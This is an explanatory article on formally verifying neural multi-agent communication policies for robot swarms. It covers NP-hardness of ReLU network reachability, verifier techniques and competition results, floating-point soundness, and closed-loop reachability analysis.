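# Formal verification of learned communication policies in robot swarms, and why neural policies resist certification

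## What is a learned communication policy, and what would it mean to verify one?

A robot swarm is a team of robots, often small drones or ground vehicles, that share a task and act without a central controller. Engineers have usually written the rules for such teams by hand, including the rules for what the robots communicate. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives the example of robot soccer, where designers have each robot report its position and its proximity to the ball at every time step. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) replaces the hand-written rules with training. Several agents act together in a simulator, which gives a numerical reward when they do well, and an algorithm adjusts the agents to increase the reward. Training produces a policy for each robot, which is a rule that turns the robot's observations and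 the messages it receives into an action. Researchers call the communication learned when the policy also produces messages whose content and meaning arise in training.

The policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical weights are set by training, and an engineer can learn little about what a drone will do by reading them. Simulation shows how the policy behaves only in the situations simulated. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a model of the system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, claim that neural policies cannot be formally verified. Their test task is small enough to describe in full, but it includes most of what makes verification hard.

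### One step of one drone

In the task, a team of identical drones must capture three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid. Farooq and Iqbal use teams of three, five and seven. An episode ends after 200 time steps or once the team has captured all three targets.

At each step, a drone observes a list of 14 numbers covering its own position and velocity, whether a target lies within a sensing range of 2, and how many neighbours it has. Its network condenses the information it has into a message, a single whole number between 1 and 128, which the drone broadcasts. Every drone within a distance of 8 receives this code, so which drones can communicate changes as the team moves. The receiving drone's network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each incoming code and adds the vectors together, giving some senders more weight than others. It uses this sum and the drone's own observation to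 select one of five actions: stay, up, down, left or right. All drones act in parallel, the grid updates, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, drone *i* has an observation oᵢ and computes the sum cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ zⱼ over its neighbours *j*, where zⱼ is the vector for the code that drone *j* sent and αᵢⱼ is a learned weight. Its policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, cᵢ), the probability of action aᵢ given oᵢ and cᵢ. This notation leaves out memory, but Farooq and Iqbal train their policies with Recurrent MAPPO, an algorithm for networks that keep an internal summary of earlier steps, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

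The training reward is +10 for each captured target and +100 for capturing all three, less 1 for a collision (two drones in the same cell) and less 0.01 for every step. The collision penalty is a tenth of the reward for capturing a single target, so a team that collides once on its way to a full capture scores almost as much as a team that never does. Training with this reward discourages collisions but does not rule them out, so someone has to determine afterwards how often the trained policy collides.

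### The decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No robot sees the whole situation, each acts on its own information, and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions that all the robots take in it. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple, which with Ωᵢ for the observations reads

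⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

For the drones, I is the set of team members and S is the set of states. A state consists of the position of every drone and target on the grid and which targets the team has captured. Aᵢ is the set of actions drone *i* can take. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the joint action a, one action per drone, turns state s into state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. Ωᵢ is the set of observations drone *i* can make, and O gives the probability of each joint observation after an action. H is the number of steps, here 200, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

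A solution is a joint policy made up of one local policy per robot, which maps the robot's own history of actions and observations to its next action. Policies that react only to the latest observation are simpler, but Amato points out that they can be arbitrarily worse, which is why designers accept the added complexity of memory. Communication can be modelled without new mathematics by adding each possible message to the sender's actions and the receiver's observations. Sending a message is then an action that changes what a neighbour observes.

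*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. In Amato's example, four agents with four actions and five observations each have about 10 to the power of 23.5 million joint policies to choose from over ten steps. These results concern the search for an optimal policy, not verification, which means deciding whether one finished policy has a given property.

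Practitioners settle for good policies, usually through centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, in the simulator, the algorithm may use information that no robot will have later, such as the full state or the other robots' observations. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), for instance, trains a second network, the critic, which takes in the internal states and actions of all agents and estimates how much reward will follow. This estimate determines the direction in which the algorithm adjusts each policy. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each agent runs on its own observations and the messages it receives. A verifier therefore has to handle several networks, often with identical weights, each with a partial view and exchanging messages with the others.

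### Messages nobody designed

CommNet, by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, is the simplest of the well-known designs. Each agent broadcasts a vector of real numbers and receives the average of the others' vectors or, in a local variant, of the vectors from agents within range. Because the average changes smoothly with each vector, the training algorithm can trace a receiver's error back into the sender's network and change what the sender transmits.

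In TarMAC, Das and colleagues keep the continuous vectors but replace the plain average with a weighted one. Each message contains a signature, which describes the agents it suits, and the content itself. The receiver produces a query vector, and the more closely the query matches the signature, the more weight the content gets in the receiver's sum.

The drones in the grid task use VQ-VIB (vector-quantised variational information bottleneck), which Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*. The sender's network computes the centre and spread of a bell curve, draws a random vector from it, and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The sender only has to transmit the entry's number, which takes 7 bits for a codebook of 128 entries. Training balances three aims: succeeding at the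 task, letting a listener reconstruct what the sender saw, and keeping the information in the messages as low as possible.

No designer assigns a meaning to these numbers. In a forerunner of the drone system with 16 codes, Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, looked for meanings after training. They found that codes 1 to 4 went mainly with the discovery of a target, 5 to 8 with obstacle avoidance, 9 to 12 with requests for coordination and 13 to 16 with status updates. These correlations in the team's behaviour are too weak to support a proof, which could rely on a hand-written protocol because the protocol defines what a code means in every circumstance.

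### What there is to claim

"The swarm is safe" is too vague to prove or refute. The narrowest claim that can be proved or refuted concerns one decision, for example that a drone in the top row of the grid never chooses "up", whatever else it observes and whichever messages it receives. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and defines it with two sets. X contains the inputs under consideration, here all those with a top-row position, and Y contains the unsafe outputs, here those that rank "up" above the other actions. The policy f violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X. This definition does not include the other drones, the movement rules or time.

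A drone might shuttle between two empty cells for the whole episode. None of its decisions would be unsafe, but it would never find a target. It would violate the claim "from every starting cell, the drone reaches a target within 200 steps", which concerns a whole run. Checking such a claim requires both the policy and a model of the environment, because each action affects the next observation. Engineers call this combination the closed loop. Checking that something bad never happens also requires both. For such claims, Marzari and colleagues require that the system never enters an unsafe state from any state in a given starting set. They warn that a policy can be robust at each step and still fail over a long run as errors accumulate. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual terms, in which "something bad never happens" is a safety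 property and "something good will eventually happen" is a liveness property.

"No two drones ever occupy the same cell" is a claim about the team. Garg and colleagues separate properties that can be checked from a single robot's state, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, from those that require the joint state of all robots. They place both avoiding collisions between robots and maintaining a connected communication network in the second group. If two drones have one empty cell between them and both move into it, they collide, even though each moved into a cell that was free. Farooq and Iqbal describe a drone's observation as including the number of its neighbours but not their positions, so on that description any warning would have to come through the messages.

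Marzari and colleagues propose that a cooperative team be counted as violating a shared property when at least one agent's own policy can break it. A verifier can then check the agents one at a time, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when such checks are enough to establish that the team is safe. The checks are not enough for the two drones and the empty cell unless the property forbids each drone from entering any cell that a neighbour might also enter, and a team under that rule would often stand still.

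### How to write "at most 1%"

Farooq and Iqbal do not demand that their drones never collide, only that collisions be rare. They write this in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for statements about how likely a run is to go a certain way:

P≤0.01 [ ◇ collision ]

The diamond means "eventually, at some step of the run", so the formula requires the probability of ever colliding to be at most 1%. A box, □, means "at every step", so P≥0.90 [ □ connected ] requires at least a 90% probability that the communication network stays connected throughout the run. A bound on the diamond sets a deadline, such as 200 steps in P≥0.50 [ ◇≤200 all captured ]. PRISM, a model checker that computes such probabilities for finite models, accepts nearly the same notation. To check the collision requirement for two drones, a user defines a collision as `(x1=x2) & (y1=y2)`, runs the query `P=?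 [F collide]`, where F is the diamond, and compares the result with 0.01.

The grid follows fixed rules, so chance enters Farooq and Iqbal's model mainly through the starting positions, which the model draws uniformly from all cells. The formula then allows, roughly, at most one random placement in a hundred to lead to a collision within 200 steps. It does not limit the risk for a team that takes off from one crowded corner, and Farooq and Iqbal list clustered starts among the cases their guarantees do not cover.

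### Testing, estimating, proving, certifying

Engineers can support such a statement in different ways. Testing means running the policy in selected situations and looking for failures. One failure disproves a claim that something never happens, but finding no failures does not prove it, so Marzari and colleagues regard empirical validation alone as insufficient where safety is critical. Statistical estimation supports a stronger conclusion because it draws the situations at random from a stated distribution. If fifty of ten thousand random episodes end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 0.5%, with a calculable margin of error. The estimate applies only to that distribution and holds with a stated confidence rather than certainty.

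A proof covers every case in the model, including cases so rare that no sample would contain them. This is true even when the property is a probability bound. A model checker can prove that the probability of a collision is at most 1% by calculating it from all reachable states of a finite model, while counting collisions in sampled runs can only estimate that probability. Both results apply only to the model, and whether the model matches the drone is a separate question.

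Verifiers differ in what they guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always returns an answer given enough time. Many tools give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce over a whole region of inputs, and possibly other outputs too. If nothing in the set is unsafe, the property holds. If something is, the network may actually be unsafe or the estimate may just be too loose, and the tool may end without a verdict. Marzari and colleagues class the verifier Marabou as sound and complete, for example, and PyRAT as sound only.

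For anyone who wants to fly a swarm, certification is an authority's finding that a product meets the authority's rules. A proof about a network may be part of the evidence, depending on what aviation and road authorities ask for, but it is not itself certification. Machine-learning papers often use the word for the proof. When Marzari and colleagues write of methods that "provably certify" a policy's behaviour, they mean proof, and no authority is involved.

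### "Cannot be formally certified"

Farooq and Iqbal state that "neural policies cannot be formally certified", for two reasons. The first is that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles all cases in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The second is that the number of joint states grows as |S|ᴺ, where |S| is the number of states of one agent and N is the number of agents. One drone can be in any of 400 cells, so two drones have 160,000 possible combinations. Farooq and Iqbal conclude that verifying the network directly is intractable, and they instead verify a decision tree that imitates it.

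By "certified" they must mean "proved", since both reasons concern how much work a proof takes. An aviation engineer would more likely take the sentence to mean that no authority could approve such a swarm, and on that reading NP-hardness matters only if the authority insists on a proof about the network. Even if "certified" means "proved", the reasons don't fully support the sentence. They describe how fast the work can grow, but they don't show that the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, or rule out a proof for one particular network and one small team. For claims about a single decision the sentence is wrong as it stands, because Marzari and colleagues list several sound and complete verifiers, including Marabou, that work directly on trained policies. It is much closer to the truth for whole runs of a team with memory and messages,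 because Marzari and colleagues also list both recurrent policies and multi-agent systems among the field's open challenges.

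## Why is it hard to prove anything about a single neural network?

Even a claim about one decision, such as that a drone in the top row never chooses "up", can be hard to prove. Marzari and colleagues' step-wise question asks whether the region X contains an input x for which the network's output f(x) lies in the bad region Y. If such an x exists, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If none exists, the property holds, but no number of runs can confirm that, because X usually contains infinitely many inputs.

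*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) calls this question reachability and defines X and Y each as a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. The top-row property fits this form, with Y requiring the score for "up" to be at least as high as each of the other four scores.

### Two phases for every unit

Most of the arithmetic in a network is easy to reason about. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. If units did nothing else, the whole network would be a single linear function, and the question would be a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

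The difficulty comes from the function that the unit applies to the sum. In the networks that researchers verify most often, this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has two phases. The unit is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is inactive and outputs zero when z is negative. The function is linear within each phase and bends at z = 0.

If a verifier fixes the phase of every unit, the network is linear on the inputs that produce those phases. The condition that a unit is active is also a linear inequality, so one linear program answers the question for that pattern of phases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them all could take up to 2ⁿ linear programs. Sälzer and Lange conclude from this that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the question can be solved in polynomial time, however many purely linear units the network has.

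The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, too many for any computer to check one by one.

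A verifier would not have to check all 2³⁰⁰ patterns, because most never occur. All 300 phases depend on the same five inputs, so they constrain one another. For example, the two units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) could in principle have four patterns, but one is active whenever the other is inactive, except at x = 0, where both are on the boundary. That leaves only two patterns to check. 2ⁿ is therefore an upper bound on the work, but a poor estimate of it.

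### A logical formula written as a network

Most computer scientists doubt that any method could be fast on every network, even one that avoids the patterns altogether, because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables, as in "A or B or C", and any of them may be negated. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and nobody has found a fast solver for it. If a program can quickly rewrite any such formula as a question about a network, then a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

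To build the network for the clause "A or B or C", let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

The unit computes "or". If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 0. If at least one input is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. For "not A", the network uses 1 − a in place of a. The results of all m clauses add up to m exactly when every clause is true, so Y can be the condition that the total equals m.

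This works only as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network accepts any real number. Set every input to ½. The sum inside each ReLU is then −½, with or without negations, and every clause comes out true. Even a self-contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. The construction needs a second piece for each input, and Sälzer and Lange use

ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½,

which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and nowhere else. If Y also requires all of these to be zero, the network can reach Y precisely when the formula has a solution.

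Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the original argument in *Reluplex*, their 2017 paper on the verifier from which Marabou descends. Sälzer and Lange later found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The 2017 version of the second piece was ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a + ε − 1) for a small ε. Katz and colleagues claimed that its value lies between 0 and ε only when a is close to 0 or 1, but it does so for every a from 0 to 1. At a = ½ both terms are 0, so the all-halves input passes the check. Katz and colleagues repaired this half of the proof in a different way in an extended version in 2021.

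The other half of the proof shows that the question is in NP, meaning that a short hint is enough to confirm a "yes" quickly. Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the hint, but did not show that it can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange, who did not doubt the result, instead use the pattern of phases, which needs one bit per ReLU and leaves only a linear program to solve. Together, the two halves show that the question is NP-complete. It is also decidable, because trying every pattern always produces an answer.

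Their own contribution is that very simple networks are already hard. For a formula with n variables and m clauses they build a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and a single output,

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ),

where tⱼ is the sum of the three terms of clause j. X lets each xᵢ range from 0 to 1, and Y is the single condition y = n/2. The first sum cannot exceed n/2 and gets there only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts 1 for each false clause. The output therefore reaches n/2 only at a solution of the formula. With four variables and three clauses, the network has 11 ReLUs and the question is whether y can equal 2.

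The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that the problem remains NP-hard for even simpler networks. These include networks in which every unit is a ReLU with at most two non-zero incoming weights, and networks whose weights and biases use only zero, one positive value and one negative value. Making a network shallow or its weights simple does not guarantee that it can be verified quickly.

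### What NP-hardness leaves open

The NP-hardness theorem that Farooq and Iqbal give as their first reason why neural policies cannot be certified applies to methods that must handle every network. It implies that, unless P = NP, any such method will be slow on some networks as networks grow. An engineer with a trained drone policy has one network with a fixed number of ReLUs. The theorem does not rule out a proof for that network or give any reason to think that finding one would take long. The hard cases in the theorem's proof are networks built to encode logic problems, and drone training does not aim to produce such networks.

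Even the disguised puzzles are often manageable, though how hard a network is to verify depends a good deal on the method. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs neural network verifiers on shared problems, has a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them solvable, written as networks with one hidden layer in much the way described above. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the formulas have up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. Three of the seven tools answered all 100 questions correctly. The other tools struggled, with PyRAT solving 59 and NNV solving 18. A hundred variables is not many for 3-SAT, and larger formulas would presumably defeat the three successful tools too.

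The theorem also covers only whether an unsafe input exists for a single decision. Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still, and a proof about one decision does not extend to a run of 200 decisions.

### How verifiers find an answer

Many tools first search for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the property. They start from some input in X and repeatedly nudge it in the direction that brings the output closer to Y. If the search fails, they attempt a proof, usually by computing bounds on the output that hold for every input in X.

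Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bounds. Take the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1. It computes the absolute value of x, so y really lies in [0, 1]. An interval calculation goes through the network one operation at a time:

- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- −x also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1].
- The sum lies in [0, 2].

The interval [0, 2] is correct but too wide. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the calculation bounds the two terms separately, as if they didn't contain the same x. The interval therefore leaves the property "y never exceeds 1.5" undecided, even though it is true. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the excess grows.

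Linear relaxation keeps track of x. Instead of enclosing each ReLU between two numbers, it encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z of a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. With α = 0 for both units the lower bound is 0, so the relaxation gives exactly [0, 1]. A poor choice of slopes would have been worse: α = 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second yields only y ≥ x, hence y ≥ −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes its relaxation by gradient ascent, adjusting many such choices together to tighten the final bound.

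Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim about a network. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) rises to its maximum of ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On [−1, 1], the best upper bound from straight lines is ¾, because a straight line cannot follow a ReLU's bend.

Branch and bound deals with the remaining gap by splitting X into parts. The verifier computes bounds for each part, discards the parts it has proved safe and splits the undecided ones again. In the first example, a single split at 0 makes even plain intervals exact. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]; on [0, 1] the roles are reversed. Both parts give [0, 1]. In the second example, the useful split is at ½, where the second unit switches from inactive to active. On each side of the split, the relaxation gives the true maximum of ½.

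A verifier can split the range of an input or the phase of a unit. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and phases on larger ReLU networks. Splitting phases is guaranteed to finish, at least in exact arithmetic, because once every phase is fixed the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. Because the problem is NP-hard, the verifier may have to go through all 2ⁿ patterns in the worst case. In practice, the bounds usually let it skip most of them. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative on X has only one phase there and needs no split. NeuralSAT saves further work with a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of phases leads to a contradiction, the tool records it as a new constraint and never tries that combination again.

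A VNN-COMP benchmark called Relusplitter shows how much these stable units matter. It rewrites existing networks to compute the same function with fewer stable units, which makes them harder to verify. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, and PyRAT solved 35%. An engineer who expects to verify a policy therefore has some control over the difficulty. The competition also includes image classifiers trained by methods meant to ease verification.

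### What the tools could do in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP 2025 had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer teams had voted to include. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and got nothing for running out of time. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points after scaling, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks from the two tracks, as Kaulen and colleagues report them.

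| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (turn advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet (image classification) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
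| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classification) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much verification tools have improved. The 186 questions consist of four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. When researchers first attempted them, some took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

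α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the regular track, about 95%. All 124 unsolved questions concern image classifiers, and 71 of them come from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed both that benchmark and TinyImageNet. They removed the questions that a basic relaxation could already answer and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest, so the results on these two benchmarks reflect deliberately hard questions under a short deadline. The overall 95%, by contrast, is weighted toward easier questions, since 1,080 of the 2,699 come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units.

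Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every question about VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, but failed on more than a third of those about vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters. In some of the VGGNet-16 questions, only one pixel can vary, so X is tiny and most units are likely to be stable. Transformers contain operations such as softmax that cannot be split into two linear phases.

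The next edition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 questions in all. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. For robot teams, the more important change is in the language in which participants write the questions. It can now express properties that involve several networks, or the same network applied more than once, so a user can write a question about two drones that run identical policies.

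None of these benchmarks is a learned communication policy. A drone in Farooq and Iqbal's task observes 14 numbers, which is much closer to the five inputs of ACAS Xu than to thousands of pixels, although incoming messages and the network's memory add more inputs. Current tools can therefore probably answer questions about a single decision of such a policy, provided the user can say which messages and memory values X should include. For these questions, NP-hardness is a weak reason to verify an imitation instead of the network itself.

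### Proofs over real numbers, drones with rounded ones

All the mathematics so far assumes exact real numbers. A drone's processor uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor works from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, and gives 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Processors and software libraries differ in the order they add up a unit's inputs, so the same network can return slightly different outputs on two machines.

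At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but satisfied it when they repeated the run on another. They published two sets of results, one under a rule that accepted only exact violations and one under a rule that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, the choice of rule reversed the ranking. NNV, which had reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, came first under the exact rule but last under the tolerant one, which counted 19 of its proofs as wrong.

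Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, has a counterexample planted in each of its 50 questions, so any reported proof is probably due to a bug in the verifier. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. Even if a verifier's algorithm is sound on paper, a programming error or rounding in its own calculations can lead it to declare a false property proved, so anyone relying on one tool's verdict is also relying on its code. Kaulen and colleagues list as a longer-term goal that tools output proofs in a form others can check.

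The organisers changed the rules for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the conditions changes the question, because a property that holds exactly may fail once its conditions are relaxed, in which case two contradictory answers both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within X, and the organisers run it on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses Y by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed software also rounds numbers, and for inputs very close to the boundary no verdict holds on every machine.

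A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for its faster mode on graphics processors. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues note, so a property proved for the real-valued network may not hold for the rounded network that runs on the drone.

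When a policy picks the action with the highest score, rounding can change the action only where two scores nearly tie. An engineer can allow for this by proving slightly more than the property requires, for example that in the top row the score for "up" is always below the best score by some margin. The margin has to exceed the largest rounding error that the drone's processor and software can produce, so the engineer needs a bound on that error and must check it again whenever the processor or software changes.

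## What changes when the network acts again and again?

A verifier that checks one decision takes the set of inputs X as given, but in the closed loop the policy's earlier actions help determine its later inputs. A verifier might prove that a drone turns away from every obstacle within its sensing range, yet the drone could still crash because it was flying too fast to turn in time.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which the same networks lead to both safe and unsafe flights. An aircraft is about 130 feet above another and descending. Every second, one of nine small networks issues an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot responds with an acceleration, often choosing among three. If the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second and the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, the two aircraft stay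 more than 100 feet apart vertically for the ten seconds examined. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings them closest, they do not, so a proof about the networks alone cannot distinguish the safe flight from the unsafe one.

### Enclosing every run at once

The usual method for proving something about whole runs, closed-loop reachability, follows all possible runs together:

1. Choose a set that contains every starting state, usually a box with a range for each quantity, such as position and speed.
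2. Bound the network's output over the whole set, by the same kind of bound propagation as for a single decision.
3. Put the states and the outputs through the equations of motion to get a set that contains every state possible at the next decision.
4. Return to step 2 with the new set, and continue until the run ends.

If π is the policy and f gives the next state, each new set Xₜ₊₁ must contain f(x, π(x)) for every x in Xₜ. These sets, called enclosures, may also contain states that no run enters. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, every run from the starting box is safe. If one does, the result may be inconclusive, as with a single decision. To prove that the vehicle reaches a goal, the verifier must show that an entire enclosure lies inside the goal region.

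A vehicle also keeps moving between decisions. In most of Sasaki and colleagues' test cases, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output until the next reading. The tools therefore bound the states the vehicle could reach at every moment between readings, because checking only the states at the readings could miss a drone's collision with a wall.

### How the errors accumulate

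Suppose x is a drone's distance from its target position, negative on one side and positive on the other, and the controller moves the drone halfway back at each step:

x′ = x − 0.5x.

If the drone starts anywhere in [−1, 1], its true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5], and the range halves with each further step. A tool that treats the drone's position and the controller's correction as independent intervals subtracts [−0.5, 0.5] from [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. This range includes the case in which the drone is at 1 but the controller reacts as if it were at −1.

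The next step starts from this already too wide range and multiplies its width by 1.5 again. After ten steps the enclosure is about 58 times as wide as the starting range, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of it. The controller works, but judging by the calculation, the drone may be flying away. The errors compound from step to step, as they do from layer to layer within a network. Marzari and colleagues note that enclosures become more conservative as the run gets longer.

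### Keeping track of the dependence

Better tools record how each quantity depends on the starting state. A Taylor model represents a quantity as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. In the example, a starting position x₀ becomes 0.5x₀ after one step and x₀/1024 after ten, so the enclosure is exact. CROWN-Reach, which builds on the verifier α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on the network's output with Taylor models of the motion. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets whose coordinates are polynomials in shared parameters, so it keeps track of how the coordinates vary together.

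This takes time and memory. The polynomials gain terms at each step, so a tool has to cut them off at some order and move the dropped terms into the error interval. That interval does not record dependence, and it can grow as the plain intervals did in the example.

A tool can also split the starting box, as verifiers split X for a single decision, but the number of smaller boxes multiplies with each quantity it splits. For a quadrotor with six uncertain starting values, cutting each range into eight would give 262,144 boxes. CROWN-Reach cut three of the ranges into eight and one into two, which gave 1,024 boxes, and took almost an hour to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there.

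### What four tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" that surveys what verification tools can do without ranking them. In its 2026 category for neural controllers, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. All the controllers are feedforward networks, which have no memory, and none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

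In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes. In the unicycle benchmark, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons must steer a simple model of a car into a small goal region within 10 seconds. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to complete a proof for each of these and five other problems, according to Sasaki and colleagues.

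| Benchmark | Layers × neurons | Decisions per run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | not proved |
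| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Cart-pole | not given | 500 | 227.2, smaller start box | not proved | not proved |

The published results list no timeouts. When a tool failed, it usually finished its calculation and returned "unknown" because the enclosures were too loose. CORA spent 95 seconds on spacecraft docking, and its enclosures grew out of control although the simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear speed limit. Loose enclosures probably contribute too, because JuliaReach could prove the same speed limit when the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

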